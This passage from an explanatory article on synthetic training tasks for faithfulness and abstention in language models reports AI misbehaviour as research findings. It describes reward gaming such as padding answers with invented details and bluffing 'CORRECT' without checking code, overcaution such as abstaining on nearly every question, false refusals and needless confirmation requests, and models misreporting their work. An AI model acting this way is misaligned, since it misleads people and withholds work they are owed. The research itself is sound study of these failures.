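To make a counterfactual sample, they asked GPT-4o for a real entity similar to the true answer but different from it. For Japan, that might be South Korea. GPT-4o then wrote the question and passage from the altered triple, and South Korea became the planted answer. The passage might begin like this:

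> Super Mario is a video game series that originated in South Korea. Its hero is a plumber who crosses a colorful kingdom to rescue a princess.

A model passes if it answers "South Korea" and makes a grounding error if it answers "Japan", even though "Japan" is factually correct. Si and colleagues altered plain, multi-step and mixed samples in this way until half of the training data was counterfactual.

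### Why contradict the model's memory

If the passage is true, a model can ignore it, answer "Japan" from memory and still earn the full reward, so training on such passages may reinforce recall as much as reading. With the altered passage, only a model that uses the text will answer "South Korea". An untrained model will probably give each answer some of the time, and GRPO learns from that mixture.

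Models often fail this kind of test. For *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) took school-level multiple-choice science questions and had a language model write several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong option. One question asks why a tree branch floats on water, and the passage says that wood is magnetic. GPT-4o answered 96.3 percent of the questions correctly without a passage. When given the false passages and told to use only the information in them, it chose the option they supported 47.5 percent of the time. People scored 95 percent on a sample of the questions, so the passages were not hard to understand.

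Newer models still have this problem. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents from shared templates. The documents in each pair differed only in whether their main claim agreed with what models treat as true. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarized 66.7 percent of the contradicting documents faithfully, 32.3 percentage points lower than its rate for the agreeing ones. The gap nearly disappeared on subjective topics, where models have no firm answer.

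The gap also grew with model size, from 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 26.1 points for Llama 3.1 70B. Counterfactual passages could therefore stay useful for longer than a list of names, which a stronger model copies correctly. But many of these failures are refusals, which contain nothing made up. On safety-related documents, Claude refused to write a summary 46.6 percent of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3 percent of the time. For some dangerous medical claims, a refusal may be what the developer wants.

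Training on 5,000 false passages might also teach a model falsehoods. Si and colleagues tested this by asking the FaithEval questions without any passage, and the trained models did about as well as before. However, those questions are about school science, while the false training passages were about popular Wikipedia subjects. The test would not show whether a model now says, even without a passage, that Super Mario comes from South Korea.

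### Three rewards

In CANOE, the model first writes out its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, and finally a short answer of a few words. Markers around each part let a program separate them. The total reward is a sum of three scores, each 0 or 1:

reward = exact match + format + proxy

The exact-match score is 1 if the short answer equals the planted answer. The format score is 1 if all the markers are in place. By the end of training, the models' answers almost always had a format score of 1, so that score no longer distinguished one answer from another.

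The proxy score grades the long answer, which no simple rule can check for unsupported statements. The program replaces the original passage with the long answer and asks the model being trained the same question again. If the model gives the planted answer, the long answer scores 1. The idea is that a long answer that leads a reader to "South Korea" must have conveyed what the passage stated.

That doesn't follow for the rest of the long answer. These examples use the Super Mario passage above, and the last column gives the score one would expect if the model reads the long answer correctly:

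| Long answer | Supported by the passage? | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Super Mario originated in South Korea. | Yes | 1 |
| Super Mario originated in South Korea, where it sold ten million copies in its first year. | No, the sales figure is made up | 1 |
| Super Mario originated in Japan. | No | 0 |
| Super Mario is about a plumber who rescues a princess. | Yes, but it doesn't answer the question | 0 |
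| (a copy of the whole passage) | Yes | 1 |

The invented sales figure doesn't lower the reward because it doesn't interfere with the short answer. A model could add any number of false details and keep its full reward, as long as none of them were about the known fact. The proxy score therefore measures whether the long answer contains one particular fact, which is closer to testing for omissions than for hallucination.

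If the original passage is true, the model may also answer "Japan" from memory on the second reading, even when the long answer never mentions a country. Counterfactual samples mostly prevent this, since a model is unlikely to guess "South Korea" unless the long answer states it.

A model would also satisfy the proxy by copying the whole passage. Si and colleagues tried to discourage this by adding a reward based on the length of the long answer, but the reward made no significant difference to their results.

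An example from Si and colleagues shows how much a trained model can add. The question was what Greeks say when they break plates. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B replied that the passages didn't mention it, which Si and colleagues mark as wrong. The trained model found a sitcom character who exclaims "Opa!" after breaking plates, suggested that Greeks might say the same, and explained that the word often expresses joy or approval. Si and colleagues mark this whole answer as correct but don't print the passages, so a reader can't tell whether the explanation of the word came from the text or from the model's memory. The proxy score would be the same either way.

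### Results on eleven datasets

The table shows results, in percent, for Llama-3-8B and for a version trained on the same 10,000 samples by supervised fine-tuning. In the first five rows, a response counts as correct if it contains the right answer. In the next three, a small fact-checking model called MiniCheck passes an output only if the source supports every statement in it.

| Test | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | CANOE | GPT-4o |
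|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA (counterfactual) | 58.2 | 70.3 | 80.9 | 42.7 |
| CNQ (counterfactual) | 45.2 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 55.9 |
| FaithEval (counterfactual) | 52.0 | 43.0 | 74.6 | 47.5 |
| FiQA (true passages) | 59.3 | 59.9 | 84.9 | 79.6 |
| FollowRAG (retrieved passages, four datasets) | 44.8 | 21.0 | 51.7 | 57.8 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 64.2 | 62.2 | 74.4 | 80.7 |
| WikiLarge (simplified text) | 77.1 | 74.2 | 84.4 | 88.1 |
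| CLAPNQ (long answers) | 58.5 | 55.3 | 64.9 | 70.3 |
| Average | 57.4 | 56.4 | 73.6 | 65.3 |

CANOE improved every score, and its average is well above GPT-4o's. That lead comes entirely from the first four tests. GPT-4o scored higher than the trained 8-billion-parameter model on tests with retrieved passages, news articles, text to simplify and questions that need long answers.

The average also somewhat overstates the improvement because it counts the four FollowRAG datasets, where the gains were modest, as a single test. If all eleven datasets had equal weight, the improvement would be 13.7 points instead of 16.2. Si and colleagues emphasize a larger gain of 22.6 points, which uses exact match for most of the question-answering tests. On FiQA, the original model evidently often gave the right answer in the wrong form, since 59.3 percent of its responses contained the right answer but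 only 11.4 percent matched it exactly. After training, those figures were 84.9 and 82.7 percent.

ConFiQA and FiQA also resemble the training data. Si and colleagues took their 41 relations and their way of choosing popular subjects from the team that created both tests. They don't report whether any facts appear in both the training data and the tests.

The summaries are better evidence about hallucination. As measured with MiniCheck, the share of XSum summaries with at least one unsupported statement fell from 35.8 to 25.6 percent for Llama-3-8B, by 9.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and by 7.5 points for Qwen2.5-14B. The test has 1,000 articles, so drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance. All three models also improved on WikiLarge and CLAPNQ, though the CLAPNQ gains of 4 to 6 points are less certain because that test has only 600 questions. These improvements are more consistent than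 those from the names task, where only Orca's clinical notes clearly improved.

The benefit extended to text unlike the training passages, which were short and in English. On a Chinese test of meeting summaries, GPT-4o's score for Llama-3-8B rose from 42.2 to 65.2.

For all of these results, Si and colleagues tested the trained models with the training prompt, which asks for reasoning before the answer, but gave the original models a plain request, such as to read the passage and provide a summary. Reasoning first may reduce errors by itself, so some of the improvement could come from the prompt. Testing the original models with the training prompt would have settled this, but Si and colleagues report no such test.

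Supervised fine-tuning did much worse on the same data. It helped on ConFiQA and CNQ, but more than halved the score on retrieved passages and slightly increased unsupported statements in all three long-form tests. The model learned from correct answers that were only a few words long, which is poor preparation for writing a summary.

### What happened without the long answer

Si and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B with parts of the method removed. Here accuracy is the average over the question-answering tests, and "supported" is the average share of long outputs that passed MiniCheck. Quality is GPT-4o's rating of how readable and coherent the long outputs were.

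| Version | Accuracy | Supported | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.9 | 66.6 | 64.3 |
| Full CANOE | 73.1 | 74.6 | 79.7 |
| No long answer | 66.6 | not reported | 23.5 |
| No multi-step passages | 69.4 | 71.7 | 75.3 |
| No mixed passages | 70.2 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| No counterfactual passages | 67.8 | 69.7 | 73.7 |

Without the long answer, the model still answered questions well but became almost useless for writing. Asked to summarize an article about a struggling comedy club, it wrote "Comedy clubs". Si and colleagues do not report MiniCheck's score for this version because the score is not meaningful for such answers, since a two-word phrase makes no claim that could be unsupported.

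They describe the failure as copying spans from the text, but one of their examples isn't a copy. The model had to simplify a passage about the games Pokémon Red and Green, and its whole reply was "Pocket Monsters Red and Green". The games were called "Pocket Monsters" in Japan, but the passage as printed never uses that name, so the model probably remembered it.

The proxy reward may not be what prevented these problems, because the version without it also used a different prompt, which asked for reasoning and a single answer but no separate long answer. The experiment therefore removed both the reward and the practice in writing full sentences. Asking for a long answer without scoring it might have preserved much of the quality, but nobody seems to have tried that.

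When Si and colleagues replaced the counterfactual passages with true ones, the share of fully supported long outputs dropped by 4.9 points, more than half of the improvement over the original model. Replacing the mixed passages with plain ones lowered it by nearly as much, 4.4 points, although the mixed passages made up only a tenth of the data, so even a small number of distracting passages seems to have a large effect. Differences of about a point between these versions could easily be chance.

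### When the passage writer makes a mistake

When a program generates a list of names, the list's contents are known exactly. But GPT-4o may not follow its instructions when writing a passage, so a planted answer can be wrong for the passage the model is given.

Counterfactual passages seem especially prone to supporting the real answer as well as the invented one. GPT-4o has to describe Super Mario as South Korean even though it has learned a great deal about the real series. If it adds that a designer in Kyoto created the character, the passage supports both countries, and a model gets no credit for answering "Japan" even though that answer has some justification.

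Some relations have several correct answers. The 41 relations include awards, employers and notable works, and a passage about a famous physicist may well mention more than one award, but only the award in the triple counts as correct. Exact match can also reject a correct answer in a slightly different form, such as "USA" for "United States".

At the end of training, about 30 percent of Llama-3-8B's answers still failed exact match. Some of those failures may be due to wrong labels, but Si and colleagues don't describe any check of the passages, so the share is unknown.

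Ming and colleagues filtered their passages, requiring each to support the intended answer and no other. For some of their tests, they used a judge model and human annotators to check this. For the false science passages, they used a simpler rule and kept a passage only if it contained every word of the intended answer. In a pilot study, this rule agreed almost perfectly with human judgments. The same rule could filter CANOE's data with very little computation. A program could also discard any counterfactual passage that still mentions the true answer, though it would miss indirect clues such as the designer in Kyoto.

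### Invented facts against errors of memory

False facts can also help with questions that come without a passage. The correct answer to these questions depends on what the model learned earlier, which a trainer usually doesn't know.

*Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem using the question of when a man named John Estes was born. If the model has never seen his birth year, fine-tuning it on the correct answer, 1987, teaches it to produce a plausible year for anyone it doesn't know. The paper's method, Prereq-Tune, first teaches the model the facts that the later examples require.

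Liu and colleagues use two sets of small add-on weights, which a developer can attach to a model or remove without changing the original weights. They train the first set on facts about people who don't exist, with each fact worded in 15 ways. They then freeze that set and train the second to write biographies of those people. Since the model already has the facts, it can learn how to write a biography without learning to guess. Finally, they remove the first set, which leaves a model that can write biographies but no longer has the invented facts.

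Because the people are fictitious, the trainer controls what the model has learned about them. Liu and colleagues used this to create five versions of each person. One version of "Avery Linwood" might include only a birth year and another only a birthplace, and the correct biography contains whichever fact the model has learned. The request is the same in both cases, so the model can succeed only by using what it currently has in memory. A counterfactual passage works similarly, but its planted answer is in the prompt instead of the model's weights.

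They tested the method on biographies of 183 real people, using another language model to check each claim against Wikipedia:

| Training of Llama-3-8B | Correct claims | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on real biographies | 32.7% | 20.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on well-known people only | 41.2% | 15.4 |
| Fine-tuning on fictitious people, without the first stage | 15.4% | 20.6 |
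| Prereq-Tune on fictitious people | 45.3% | 16.0 |

The same kind of invented data helped when training included the first stage but did serious harm when it did not. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on real biographies, Prereq-Tune cut wrong claims per biography from about 14 to about 9, while correct claims stayed near 7. It beat a much simpler remedy, training only on well-known people, by about 4 points. On short factual questions, it improved accuracy by only 1.5 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

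A further test showed that the model drew on the facts in the add-on weights. Liu and colleagues made two new sets of these weights with conflicting facts about the same fictitious people. One person, for example, was an astrophysicist in one set and an architect in the other. With either set attached, the model gave the answer matching that set about 95 percent of the time. In the biographies of real people, where it had to rely on its original training, more than half of its claims were still wrong.

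## Questions whose answer has been removed

CANOE fixes the answer before GPT-4o writes the passage. A designer can also start with an answerable question and delete information needed to answer it. For example, if Suzanne's parents promise to donate $10 for the first kilometer of a 5-kilometer race and to double the amount for each further kilometer, they will donate $310. Without "5-kilometer", the total can't be determined, and a model that gives an amount has made up the length of the race.

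Removing the answer seems to give a task both of the properties it needs. Models often answer such questions anyway, and a program only has to check whether the response is "I don't know". The failures are also mostly hallucinations, unlike the badly spliced sentences that Jones and colleagues rejected, because any definite answer relies on a premise that isn't in the prompt.

A model that always says "I don't know" will pass every question whose answer has been removed, so training also has to include answerable questions. The hard part is teaching the model to tell the two kinds apart.

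### Synthetic Unanswerable Math

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, built a dataset of such questions called Synthetic Unanswerable Math. They started from 40,307 math problems, many of them from competitions, and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to make them unanswerable in one of five ways. These examples are based on the ones in their instructions to o3-mini:

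| Edit | Edited problem |
|---|---|
| Delete key information | Suzanne's race, without its length |
| Make key information vague | Nadine has more than 20 white pebbles and half as many red ones. How many does she have in all? |
| Add an unrealistic condition | A machine makes 30 cans of soda every 0 minutes. How many does it make in 8 hours? |
| Ask about something unrelated | Brittany, Alex and Jamy share 600 marbles, and Brittany gives Alex half of hers. How many does Johnson have? |
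| Delete the question | Jennifer will be 30 in ten years, and her sister will then be three times as old. How? |

o3-mini chose the edit and could decline if none suited the problem. Shi and colleagues told it to avoid words such as "unknown" and "missing", which would give the edit away, and to try solving the result. Some edits are still easy to spot without doing any math, such as a question that consists of the word "How?"

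Two of the researchers reviewed 300 random samples by hand and judged 86.93 percent of o3-mini's edits correct, compared with 66.78 percent of GPT-4o's. By their judgment, about 13 percent of the sampled edits in the chosen dataset were faulty. The reviewers' agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One published example shows how they could disagree. It states that the hands of a clock form an angle at 2:15 and asks, "What is the previous angle?" Shi and colleagues count this as unanswerable, so a model that answered 22.5 degrees would get no reward, even though that is correct if "the previous angle" means the one just mentioned.

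The reward is 1 for a correct answer to an intact problem or "I don't know" on an edited one, and 0 for anything else. Every prompt includes an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model doesn't know the answer. Shi and colleagues trained four models with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method than GRPO. PPO compares each reward with a prediction from a second network, so unlike GRPO, it doesn't need groups of answers.

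Shi and colleagues first trained the models on intact problems only, where "I don't know" is never rewarded. The refusal rate (the share of unanswerable questions on which a model says "I don't know") fell to almost zero in most cases. They call this drop the "hallucination tax". They then repeated the training with 10 percent of the problems replaced by edited ones. In each cell below, the first number is for ordinary training and the second is for training with the edited problems.

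| Model | Refusals, own test | Refusals, UMWP | Refusals, SelfAware | Accuracy, AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.55 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.15 → 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.57 → 0.47 |

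The paper's own test has 246 edited problems that people checked. UMWP consists of unanswerable word problems labeled by people, and SelfAware consists of factual questions with no known answer, such as where all aliens are located. The three larger models learned to abstain on all three tests.

Part of the change may be in wording, because the program counts only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the place reserved for the final answer. A model that wrote "cannot be determined" there would count as hallucinating. Shi and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

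The program also doesn't check the reason for abstaining. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive positive integers, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. In the original version, the list begins with 1, so the erased number is 7. With that detail removed, a model with ordinary training answered 37, based on a list of 18 numbers. The model trained on edited problems answered "I don't know" and gave the reason that infinitely many lists would fit. Only four lists fit, with 7, 21, 37 or 40 erased, but the program still counts the response as correct.

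### What the edited problems cost

Accuracy fell by at most 0.05 on four of the five tests with answerable problems. The largest drops were on AMC23, which has only 40 problems, so a drop of 0.10 means four fewer correct answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost the most there, but it had barely learned to abstain on math, so excessive caution is unlikely to explain its loss. Some of the loss may be due to chance.

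That model abstained reliably only when edited problems made up at least 30 percent of the training data. Its average refusal rate was about 0.15 when they made up 10 percent or less, and about 0.9 at 30 percent.

The share of edited problems, m, affects whether abstaining or answering earns more reward. If a model can't tell edited problems from intact ones and solves a share p of the intact ones, always abstaining earns m on average and always answering earns (1 − m)p. When 10 percent of problems are edited, abstaining earns more only if the model solves fewer than 11 percent of the intact ones. At 30 percent, that threshold rises to 43 percent, and at 50 percent, abstaining earns at least as much however many intact problems the model solves.

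Training on a high share of unanswerable problems encourages a model to give up on problems that look hard. At a 50 percent share, average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.36 to 0.25 for Llama. The 1.5-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy of about 0.49 at a 30 percent share, so it had learned to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones and was not just abstaining more.

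### False refusals

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge, citing mainly their SelfAware results. But they used only SelfAware's 1,032 unanswerable questions, and all their answerable tests were in math. A model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would score 1.00 on this test, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.99. To show that it knew its limits, they also needed to measure false refusals, where a model declines to answer a factual question that has an answer.

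Their reward doesn't encourage a model to learn those limits either. If an intact problem is too hard, "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise the score. The training teaches a model to recognize that a question is missing something, which is a different skill from recognizing that it lacks the knowledge to answer a complete question.

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) used the same problems and did count false refusals. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 worked examples, then trained it with GRPO on a mix with about 30 percent unanswerable problems. The model lost 1 point for answering "I don't know" to an answerable problem. On an unanswerable problem, it gained 0.3 for that answer and another 0.7 if it also correctly explained what was missing. A small judge model checked the explanation against a reference, which is much easier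 than checking a summary against a transcript.

They tested the model on about 2,900 questions from fields including math, medicine and world knowledge. All figures are percentages:

| Version | Correct, answerable | False refusals | Refusals, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| Original model, five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
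| Trained with no penalty for false refusals | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 |

The original model abstained twice as often on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones, which is worse than abstaining at random. Abstain-R1 abstained more than three times as often on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. It also correctly explained what was missing in 55.1 percent of unanswerable questions, up from 0.6 percent for the original model.

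Liang and colleagues also conclude that the method preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the original model. But the version trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5 percent right and almost never refused falsely, so learning to abstain lowered accuracy by about 10 points.

The version without a penalty, whose reward is closest to Shi and colleagues', abstained on more than a third of answerable questions. The same may not hold for their models, because the model, the mix and the earlier fine-tuning all differ. Still, this result is a good reason not to interpret a SelfAware score of 0.99 as self-knowledge.

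Prompting alone also raised the original model's refusal rate on unanswerable questions, from 9.4 to 59.2 percent. The prompt contained five examples, only one of them unanswerable. With the same examples, the refusal rate of the 7-billion-parameter version stayed at about 46 percent.

### When a guess is worth the risk

A reward can also teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, without anyone labeling questions as unanswerable. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is:

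p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − (1 − p)L

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which means when

L < p / (1 − p)

For a model that is 70 percent sure, the limit is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 2 points, answering scores 0.1 on average, so the model should answer. If the penalty is 3, answering loses 0.2 on average, so the model should abstain. Solving for p instead gives the abstention threshold, L / (1 + L), and the model should answer only if p is above it. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50 percent, a penalty of 3 at 75 percent and a penalty of 9 at 90 percent.

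When wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is zero and even a wild guess is worth making. Kalai and colleagues used this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain why hallucinations persist after further training. Most tests of language models score an answer as right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave abstentions no credit, and the tenth might rate "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors. Developers use these tests to choose between models and training methods, so they end up favoring models that guess.

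Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust how confident it must be before answering. The 2025 version of their paper gives the penalty for a 75 percent confidence threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3. The latest version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and adds experiments.

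One comparison tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, because it abstained on most questions. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, but GPT-5-mini would come out ahead if each wrong answer lost even a tenth of a point.

A model can apply the threshold only if it can estimate how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the test's scoring rules for abstentions and errors. The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

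### How training overshoots

A developer can build the same incentive into a training reward. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for "I don't know". If that reward is a, answering earns more on average than "I don't know" only when the model's chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2. They trained two small models on medical exam questions with four options, so random guessing gets 25 percent right.

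The smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, got 46.8 percent right when it had to answer. It never abstained when the reward for abstaining was −0.5, which sets the threshold at 25 percent. It abstained on 78 percent of questions at a reward of 0, where the threshold is 50 percent, and on all of them at 0.3. Qwen3-4B, which got 67.5 percent right when it had to answer, abstained on 16 percent at a reward of 0 and 41 percent at 0.3. The test had only about 100 questions, but the results roughly match the formula's prediction that a less accurate model starts abstaining at a lower reward.

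In other experiments, models learned to abstain far more often than the rewards justified. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one earned 0, and abstaining earned 0.05, so abstaining was worthwhile only when the chance of success was below 5 percent. After training, the model abstained 99.9 percent of the time. The same training without a reward for abstaining produced a model that answered 49.3 percent of the questions correctly, so abstaining almost every time was a very poor strategy.

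The way GRPO compares answers helps explain this. An untrained model rarely completes a multi-step search, so many of its groups of answers contain no correct one. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward for abstaining. Until the model has learned to find correct answers, a reward of 0.05 therefore pushes it toward abstaining as hard as a reward of 1.

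In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with factual questions that models answer from memory, and called it the "abstention trap". They scored right answers 1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1. Most of the groups that could teach a model anything about abstaining contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In one setting, the model soon abstained on every question and could not recover because every group was unanimous.

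A model can also fail in the opposite way, by never abstaining. Before training, Granite said "I don't know" on only 0.03 percent of open-ended math problems. After Jha and colleagues trained it with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it never abstained, because there were almost no abstentions to reinforce.

### Rewards that adapt to the model

KARL changes the reward according to what the model gets right. If any answer in a group is correct, the model evidently has some chance on the question, so abstaining costs 1 point, the same as a wrong answer. If none is correct, abstaining earns 1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use a plain reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else, which lets the model improve before it learns to give up. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 19,200 questions from the NaturalQuestions dataset and compared several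 rewards, with these results in percent:

| Training | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| 1 for right, 0 otherwise | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| 1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

Gao and colleagues emphasize that, compared with the untrained model, KARL cut wrong answers by 38.6 points and raised correct answers by 4.0. But training that never rewarded abstention produced 13.6 points more correct answers than KARL did.

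Which version is best depends on L, the penalty for a wrong answer. On these figures, KARL scores highest when L is between about 0.5 and 1.5 points. Guessing scores highest below that range, and the more cautious fixed reward scores highest above it. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, KARL is best only between about 0.3 and 0.75, so the fixed reward does better at the penalty of 1 that it was designed for.

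KARL's rule also encourages some guessing. If a model has a 10 percent chance of answering a question correctly, a group of eight answers will contain at least one correct answer 57 percent of the time, and training will then discourage abstention. If mistakes are harmful, 10 percent is a low threshold for encouraging an answer.

Excessive refusal can spread to other tasks. After training on factual questions with the fixed reward, Llama abstained on 28.1 percent of the reasoning problems in BIG-Bench Hard, and its accuracy fell from 64.3 to 53.4 percent. With KARL, it abstained on 11.3 percent and its accuracy was 62.5 percent.

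Zhang and colleagues' method, AWA-RL, sets a separate reward for abstaining on each question. They first estimate how often a model trained without abstention answers the question correctly, and they set a higher reward for questions it gets right less often. A setting they call the "courage" factor lowers this reward to encourage the model to keep searching. At their preferred setting, the reward starts at about 0.45 for a question answered correctly 5 percent of the time and about 0.13 for one answered correctly half the time. If the model abstains more than expected, the reward falls for every question.

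This raised precision, the share of attempted answers that were right, from 0.559 to 0.662 for a model first trained on 5,000 worked examples of searches. Accuracy over all questions fell from 0.552 to 0.529, but the share of questions answered wrongly also fell, from about 44 to 28 percent. That reduction is worth the lost accuracy unless wrong answers do almost no harm.

Zhang and colleagues also mixed in unanswerable questions, as Shi and colleagues had done, and got opposite results with two starting models. With 30 percent unanswerable questions, a model trained from scratch abstained 52.2 percent of the time, and its accuracy fell from 0.472 to 0.305. The model that had practiced searching abstained only 1.8 percent of the time. A mix that works for math problems may therefore fail badly on another task, or on the same task with a different starting model.

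### Impossible tasks in OpenAI's training

At least one large laboratory has trained a released model on tasks it couldn't complete. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes rewarding gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, for admitting that it couldn't do what it was asked. Some of these tasks were coding jobs with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access. In others, OpenAI disabled a tool the model needed, such as a web browser, or made it return errors. OpenAI also removed important content from requests, for example by asking about an image that wasn't there.

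These tasks apply the idea behind the edited math problems to work in which a model takes actions. The designer has broken the browser, so any search result the model reports is made up. But recognizing an honest admission is harder than matching "I don't know", because a model can word the admission in many ways or bury it in a long report. In its account of the training, OpenAI doesn't explain how it graded the admissions.

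OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor, o3, and measured how often each misrepresented what it had done. The rate fell from 47 to 17 percent on coding tasks, from 61 to 11 percent with broken browsing tools, and from 87 to 9 percent on questions about missing images. However, the two models differ in many ways besides this training, and the tests closely resemble the training tasks.

The gain is much smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader outside test of questions that a model should decline to answer. On this test, gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53 percent of the questions and o3 on 44 percent. OpenAI does not report the corresponding rate of false refusals, so even this gain could partly reflect a general tendency to abstain more.

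OpenAI has continued to test for these behaviors, and its card for a later model, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, adds a test for unnecessary requests for confirmation, which GPT-5.1 Thinking had made. A model that keeps asking permission avoids falsely claiming success but leaves work undone that it could have finished.

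## The trade-off between frequent failure and a cheap check

A synthetic task should make the model hallucinate often and should be easy to check automatically. These requirements conflict because a model has the most opportunity to make things up when it writes freely about a long, realistic document, and a program has very little to check that kind of writing against.

Designers make checking easier by removing that freedom. Jones and colleagues, for instance, worded the names prompt so that only one answer was correct. These restrictions also make it easier for a capable model to answer correctly, and the result looks nothing like a clinical note.

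A designer can restore the difficulty by lengthening the list, adding reasoning steps or scattering the facts across more documents, and checking the answers takes about as much work as before. But the extra failures may be omissions and oversights rather than fabrications.

### The tasks compared

| Task | What provokes failure | What the program checks | What the check misses | Is a failure a hallucination? |
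|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names retrieval | A long list of random names and a request for five | Whether every name is on the list, or whether the whole answer is exactly right | The membership check passes omissions and an empty answer | Yes under the membership check, not always under exact match |
| Number dictionaries | Hundreds of similar number pairs | The number and the dictionary it came from | Little, because the answer is so short | Not if the number comes from another pair |
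| PhantomWiki | Chains of relations across many articles | Overlap with the correct names (F1) | An invented name can raise the score if it comes with an extra correct one | Only if the person isn't in the articles |
| Documents built from a database | Facts scattered over long texts | Whether the answer equals the database's result | Mistakes in the documents themselves | Often not, since the model may overlook a fact or add badly |
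| CANOE | Passages that contradict the model's memory | Whether the short answer equals the planted one | Inventions elsewhere in the long answer | Usually, if the model answers from memory |
| Edited math problems | A missing premise | Whether the final answer is "I don't know" | Whether the stated reason is right | Mostly, apart from faulty edits |

As the text becomes more natural, the program checks less of what the model writes. It can check every word of the answer on the names task, but only one fact in CANOE, whose passages read like encyclopedia articles. The edited math problems come closest to meeting both requirements, but their correct response is always "I don't know", so they teach a model when to decline to answer and very little about writing a faithful paragraph.

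### Planted answers and certificates

Designers can ease this trade-off by fixing the answer before writing the prompt, because they can then make the passage harder to read without making the answer harder to check. For example, a designer could plant ten facts in a passage and check all ten, but the model could still invent another fact that those checks would miss.

A designer can also require the model to provide a certificate, which is evidence that a program can verify. Certificates are useful when evidence is much harder to find than to check. For example, it may take an hour to find an input that breaks a piece of software, but only a fraction of a second to run the software on that input. The model can reason in any way and at any length, because the program checks only the certificate.

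For a summary, a quotation is the natural certificate. If a model writes that a committee approved the budget, it could be required to quote the sentence in the transcript that shows this, and a program could immediately confirm that the sentence is there. This would catch invented quotations, but the program couldn't tell whether a real quotation supports the claim. A quotation also can't show that the committee never discussed the budget, because checking that requires reading the entire transcript.

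### When only one answer can be checked

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what a model learns when one answer has a certificate and the opposite answer doesn't. In one task, the model must say whether a short Python function is correct. If it answers BUGGY, it must supply a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. A program runs the function on that input and compares the result with a reference solution's. If the model answers CORRECT, no comparable check exists, because a function can pass tests and still have a bug.

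Any reward for answering CORRECT must therefore be given without proof that the program is correct. When the tests miss a bug, the model can earn that reward without examining the code, which Bottman and Oblomkov call a bluff. In their experiment, they had tests that would have exposed every bug, but they chose not to run them, so that each buggy program represented one whose bug the tests miss.

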